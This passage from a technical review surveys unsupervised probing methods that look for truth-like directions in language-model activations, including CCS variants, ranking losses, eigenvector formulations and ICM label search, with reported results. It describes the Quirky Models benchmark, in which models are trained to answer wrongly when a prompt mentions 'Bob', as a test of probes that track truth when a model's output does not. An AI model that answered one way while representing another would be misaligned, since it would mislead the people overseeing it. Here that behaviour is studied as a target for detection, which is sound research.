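The α term rewards readings that vary a lot between statements, as CCS's confidence term does. The γ term rewards opposite readings for a statement and its negation. V is the variance among paraphrases of a statement, and S measures how far apart labelled true and false statements are, if the researcher has any labels. Setting α and γ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between paired activations.

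Suppose two paraphrases of "Cats are mammals" have readings of 2.2 and 0.6 along one direction, and 1.5 and 1.3 along another. Both pairs average 1.4, but the variance is 0.64 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second, so the paraphrase term favours the second. The term should penalise directions that track features of wording, such as the number of letters, but it would not penalise a direction that tracks Alice's opinion, because she would accept a paraphrase of anything she believes.

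EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark of 12 tasks. Its models are fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob, where a probe should keep tracking the truth even though the model's output does not. With one style of prompt, the best VINC-S settings had an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers. A supervised probe based on the difference between the average true and false activations scored 0.63, and PCA scored 0.611.

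The negation term lowered the average score, and the best settings all left it out and included the variance term. Paraphrase agreement was "slightly useful" at most. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. The benchmark may have been a poor fit, because the probes read activations at the appended answer, a position the fine-tuning had not covered. The researchers thought that more capable models might represent paraphrases more consistently, which would make the paraphrase constraint worth trying again.

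### Comparisons between items

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, replaced negation with constraints on rankings, such as the order of countries by size. They could have kept the CCS loss and asked about each pair of countries, but the number of texts grows quickly with the length of the list. Most of their probes instead read one text per item, such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank, and gave it a score s between 0 and 1. The loss then compared the scores. In the simplest version, for items A and B and a chosen margin m, it is

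min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) )

The first part is zero when B is ahead of A by at least m, and the second is zero when A is ahead of B by at least m. The loss takes the smaller part because the probe is trained without labels for which item should come first.

The six datasets used to test the method included adjectives ordered by intensity and product reviews ordered by how favourable they are. For two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes ranked items better than prompting did. The two approaches performed more similarly for MPT-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The best-performing loss compared three items at a time and required one of two items to be closer to the third by at least the margin.

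These results say little about logical constraints, because the simplest loss simplifies to

max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|)

The pairwise loss requires only that the two items' scores differ by at least m. A probe that gives each item a single number can't put A above B, B above C and C above A, so its rankings are consistent whatever the loss is. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and with a margin of 0.1 every one of them can have zero loss. This parallels the theorem that any labelling of the questions can satisfy CCS. The three-item loss also favors no order, because it too depends only on the distances between scores.

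Stoehr and colleagues tried a law that applies to the whole list. In a ranking of four items, four have rank 1 or higher, three have rank 2 or higher, two have rank 3 or higher and one has rank 4. The probe gives each item a probability of reaching each rank, and the loss requires these probabilities, summed across the items, to equal 4, 3, 2 and 1 for ranks 1 to 4. All 24 possible orders of the items satisfy this law. Methods that handled the whole list at once were generally more volatile than the others.

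The probes' success must therefore come largely from the activations. When a question is about size, size is probably one of the main differences between the activations for different countries, so training a probe to spread the scores out will tend to pick out size. Stoehr and colleagues also tested probes on rankings that were not used in training, and they did not do much worse than supervised probes. This suggests that the probes had found a real feature rather than an arbitrary order. As in CCS, the sign remained unknown, and the evaluation counted a reversed ranking as correct.

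### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Readings near zero look consistent whatever they measure, so Schouten and Bloem concluded that a probe should be chosen to make its readings opposite relative to their size. They turned this goal into a problem with an exact solution.

For a contrast pair with readings r⁺ and r⁻ along a direction of length one, their first version measures how much larger the squared difference is than the two squared readings together:

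(r⁺ − r⁻)² − (r⁺)² − (r⁻)² = −2r⁺r⁻

The total of this score over all pairs is high when paired readings have opposite signs and are far from zero. The best direction is an eigenvector of a matrix calculated from the activations, which means the matrix stretches it without turning it. The amount of stretching, called the eigenvalue, equals the direction's total score. The second version divides the square of the readings' sum by the sum of their squares, and lower values are better. The table compares three invented pairs, starting with the cat pair from the original description of CCS.

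| Readings | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and −1.4 | 6.16 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 2 | −8 | 2 |
| 0.02 and −0.02 | 0.0008 | 0 |

A detector for a word that appears in both texts (second row) does badly under both versions. The versions differ in the third row, where the difference version still gives an advantage to prominent features, while the ratio version ignores size and would accept a very faint feature.

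Unlike CCS, neither the difference version nor the ratio version depends on a random start. On Llama-2-7b, both nearly matched CCS on the datasets where CCS gave the same accuracy from every start. Where CCS's accuracy varied, they usually scored between its best and worst runs. On SNLI, with activations from the answer word, CCS ranged from 49 to 90 percent, while the difference version scored 82 percent and the ratio version 73 percent.

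Solving the problem also produces a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by eigenvalue, so a researcher can see whether more than one feature is consistent. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest for Amazon product reviews, while the eigenvalues for SNLI decreased gradually. CCS was least reliable on the datasets with no single dominant eigenvalue.

COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, had two eigenvalues that stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts with the most extreme readings along the first direction and found that it separated pleasant from unpleasant answers. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the best CCS run. Both features satisfy the negation constraint because the two choices in COPA often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. For example, one question describes a host serving dinner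 and asks whether the guests were gracious or went hungry.

The list makes such rivals visible, but someone still has to work out what each direction represents. Even a single large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that its direction represents truth, because Alice's opinion would also produce one if it were the only prominent feature that reverses between the two texts.

The method extends to larger groups of texts. Schouten and Bloem took four statements about each city, varying the country and whether the statement included "not", and looked for directions along which the four readings cancel out. They found three, shown here by the plus or minus sign of each reading.

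| Statement | First direction: truth | Second: truth without the "not" | Third: affirmative or negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | − | − | + |
| Paris is not in France | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | + | − | − |

Every column has two plus signs and two minus signs, so requiring the readings to cancel cannot single out truth, but more specific requirements can. The law of negation excludes the second direction, the reversing direction from *Truth is Universal*. Requiring opposite readings for the two affirmative statements excludes the third, although this assumes that one of the two countries is right.

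The sum rule for "and" and "or" would fit into the same method. If a truth feature has a reading of v for every true statement and −v for every false one, then

r(A) + r(B) − r(A and B) − r(A or B) = 0

The equation still holds if the researcher normalises each type of sentence separately, because the averages also satisfy it. Schouten and Bloem did not try compound statements.

### Searching for labels instead of a probe

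Logical consistency has had a more visible effect outside probing. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels and then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores each set of labels by

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from the other labeled examples in its prompt. It is the sum of the labels' log probabilities. Simple rules determine which labels contradict each other. For example, two different answers to a math problem cannot both be right.

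One example uses four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking tests. There are 16 ways to label them true or false. Two opposite comparisons cannot both be true, and the example treats this as requiring opposite labels, which leaves four ways. Two of these are easy to predict because they follow one concept throughout, either harmlessness or its reverse. The model's understanding of "harmless" and "true" then favours the correct one.

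ICM therefore uses the meaning of the words in the prompt to resolve the sign ambiguity. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time and repairs contradictions as they arise. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. A method that could not distinguish true from false would probably have ended up with reversed labels.

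The table compares the accuracy of ICM, CCS, and fine-tuning on labels from people or answer keys. The task in the Alpaca dataset is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses.

| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca (chatbot responses) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

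Wen and colleagues attribute most of their method's performance to mutual predictability. Without the logical rules, the search can give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. This happened almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA, where removing the rules made results only moderately worse. On this account, the rules mainly prevent a trivial solution, as the confidence term was meant to do in CCS.

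Mutual predictability also fails when the intended labels follow an arbitrary rule. When the "better" poem in each pair was secretly the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing the model had learned linked a poem's quality to the sun, so making the labels more consistent with one another could not reveal the intended ones.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, later tested which parts of ICM are needed and found that the logical rules matter more than Wen and colleagues had suggested. For each GSM8K problem, if the model's highest-scoring solution had a positive score, they marked it and any others that reached the same answer as true. They marked all remaining solutions as false. Fine-tuning on these corrected predictions worked almost as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca,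 but not for TruthfulQA.

Adding bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions become the labelled examples in its next prompt, closed 83 to 100 percent of the performance gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. This method never calculates mutual predictability, but it may raise it indirectly, since the model predicts each new label from the existing ones. Both studies therefore indicate that consistency helps, but how much it contributes remains uncertain.

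The TruthfulQA result needs a correction because the true labels leaked into the consistency rule. In both studies, two answers to the same question counted as consistent only if their predicted labels matched when their true labels matched, and differed when their true labels differed. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all labelled false, so the rule required the search to label all four true or all four false. If the model correctly labelled one as false, the rule then gave the correct label for the other three. A researcher without labels could not apply this rule, and it may explain much of the gap between ICM and CCS on this dataset.

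Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled 256 examples. A probe they tried that was inspired by mutual predictability performed about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods favouring directions that separate the examples by a wide margin.

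*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps to explain when such searches should work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to all its answers. This differs from obeying the laws of probability. Maximising coherence succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. If the model has learned a widespread human error as a consistent pattern, the most coherent labels may repeat that error.

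Tests with distracting features support the same conclusion. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping without the logical rules as a less compute-intensive stand-in for ICM. Like most of the other methods, it tracked political leaning on the politicians' statements. It did better on comments from a news site, where it was the only unsupervised method that clearly detected sexually explicit content instead of toxicity when prompted to. The team left more sophisticated consistency properties to later work.

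### Does the loss matter more than the sentences?

All these methods depend on a researcher's choice of related texts, and that choice may explain more of their success than the loss does. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons, who pointed out in 2023 that PCA on contrast pairs was about 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS in the original experiments. He suggested that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues found much the same, and showed that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent methods that are each 90 percent accurate would agree 82 percent of the time.

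The extra agreement is weak evidence that the consistency term has no effect, because any two competent methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. PCA also favors opposite readings within a pair, so the comparison does not show how well a method would do without the law of negation.

Schouten and Bloem found cases where the two methods give different results. Their results depend on whether the activations come from the answer word or from the full stop after it.

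| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | Difference version, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |

At the full stop, PCA's first direction was close to useless on these three datasets, probably because some other feature varied more than truth did. The second direction still carried the information, with 97 percent accuracy on cities and 92 percent on Amazon reviews. CCS and the difference version found that information because they put more weight on opposite readings. A logical constraint can therefore matter a great deal when truth is not the most prominent feature.

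This result conflicts with EleutherAI's finding that the variance term helped and the negation term did not. When each statement has only one paraphrase, VINC-S with only its negation term is the same method as the difference version. The two projects used different models and tests. Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy on new examples from the same dataset, while EleutherAI measured transfer to harder questions and to prompts that made the model err. A constraint could improve accuracy within a dataset without improving transfer.

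The choice of text has effects of similar size. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts for TruthfulQA on Chinchilla. Telling the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means clustering, but other models showed no clear pattern. In COPA, the wording of the choices made sentiment a feature that a probe could find instead of credence, and no change to the negation loss could have ruled it out.

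Other changes to CCS can also raise accuracy without adding a new logical law. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) describes probes that rely on two classes excluding each other, which is another form of negation. The probes combine this constraint with prior probabilities, new loss functions and an ensemble weighted by confidence. On batches of yes-no classification problems, the method matched the best general-purpose models of the time with far less computation.

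For compound statements, the effect of the training sentences is hard to separate from the effect of the loss. A law about "and" can affect training only if the data contains a conjunction together with its parts, and those extra sentences could improve a probe even without the law. *CCS on compound sentences* describes probes trained on compounds with the ordinary loss. A full comparison would also need probes trained on the same sentences with an added loss term that links each compound to its parts.
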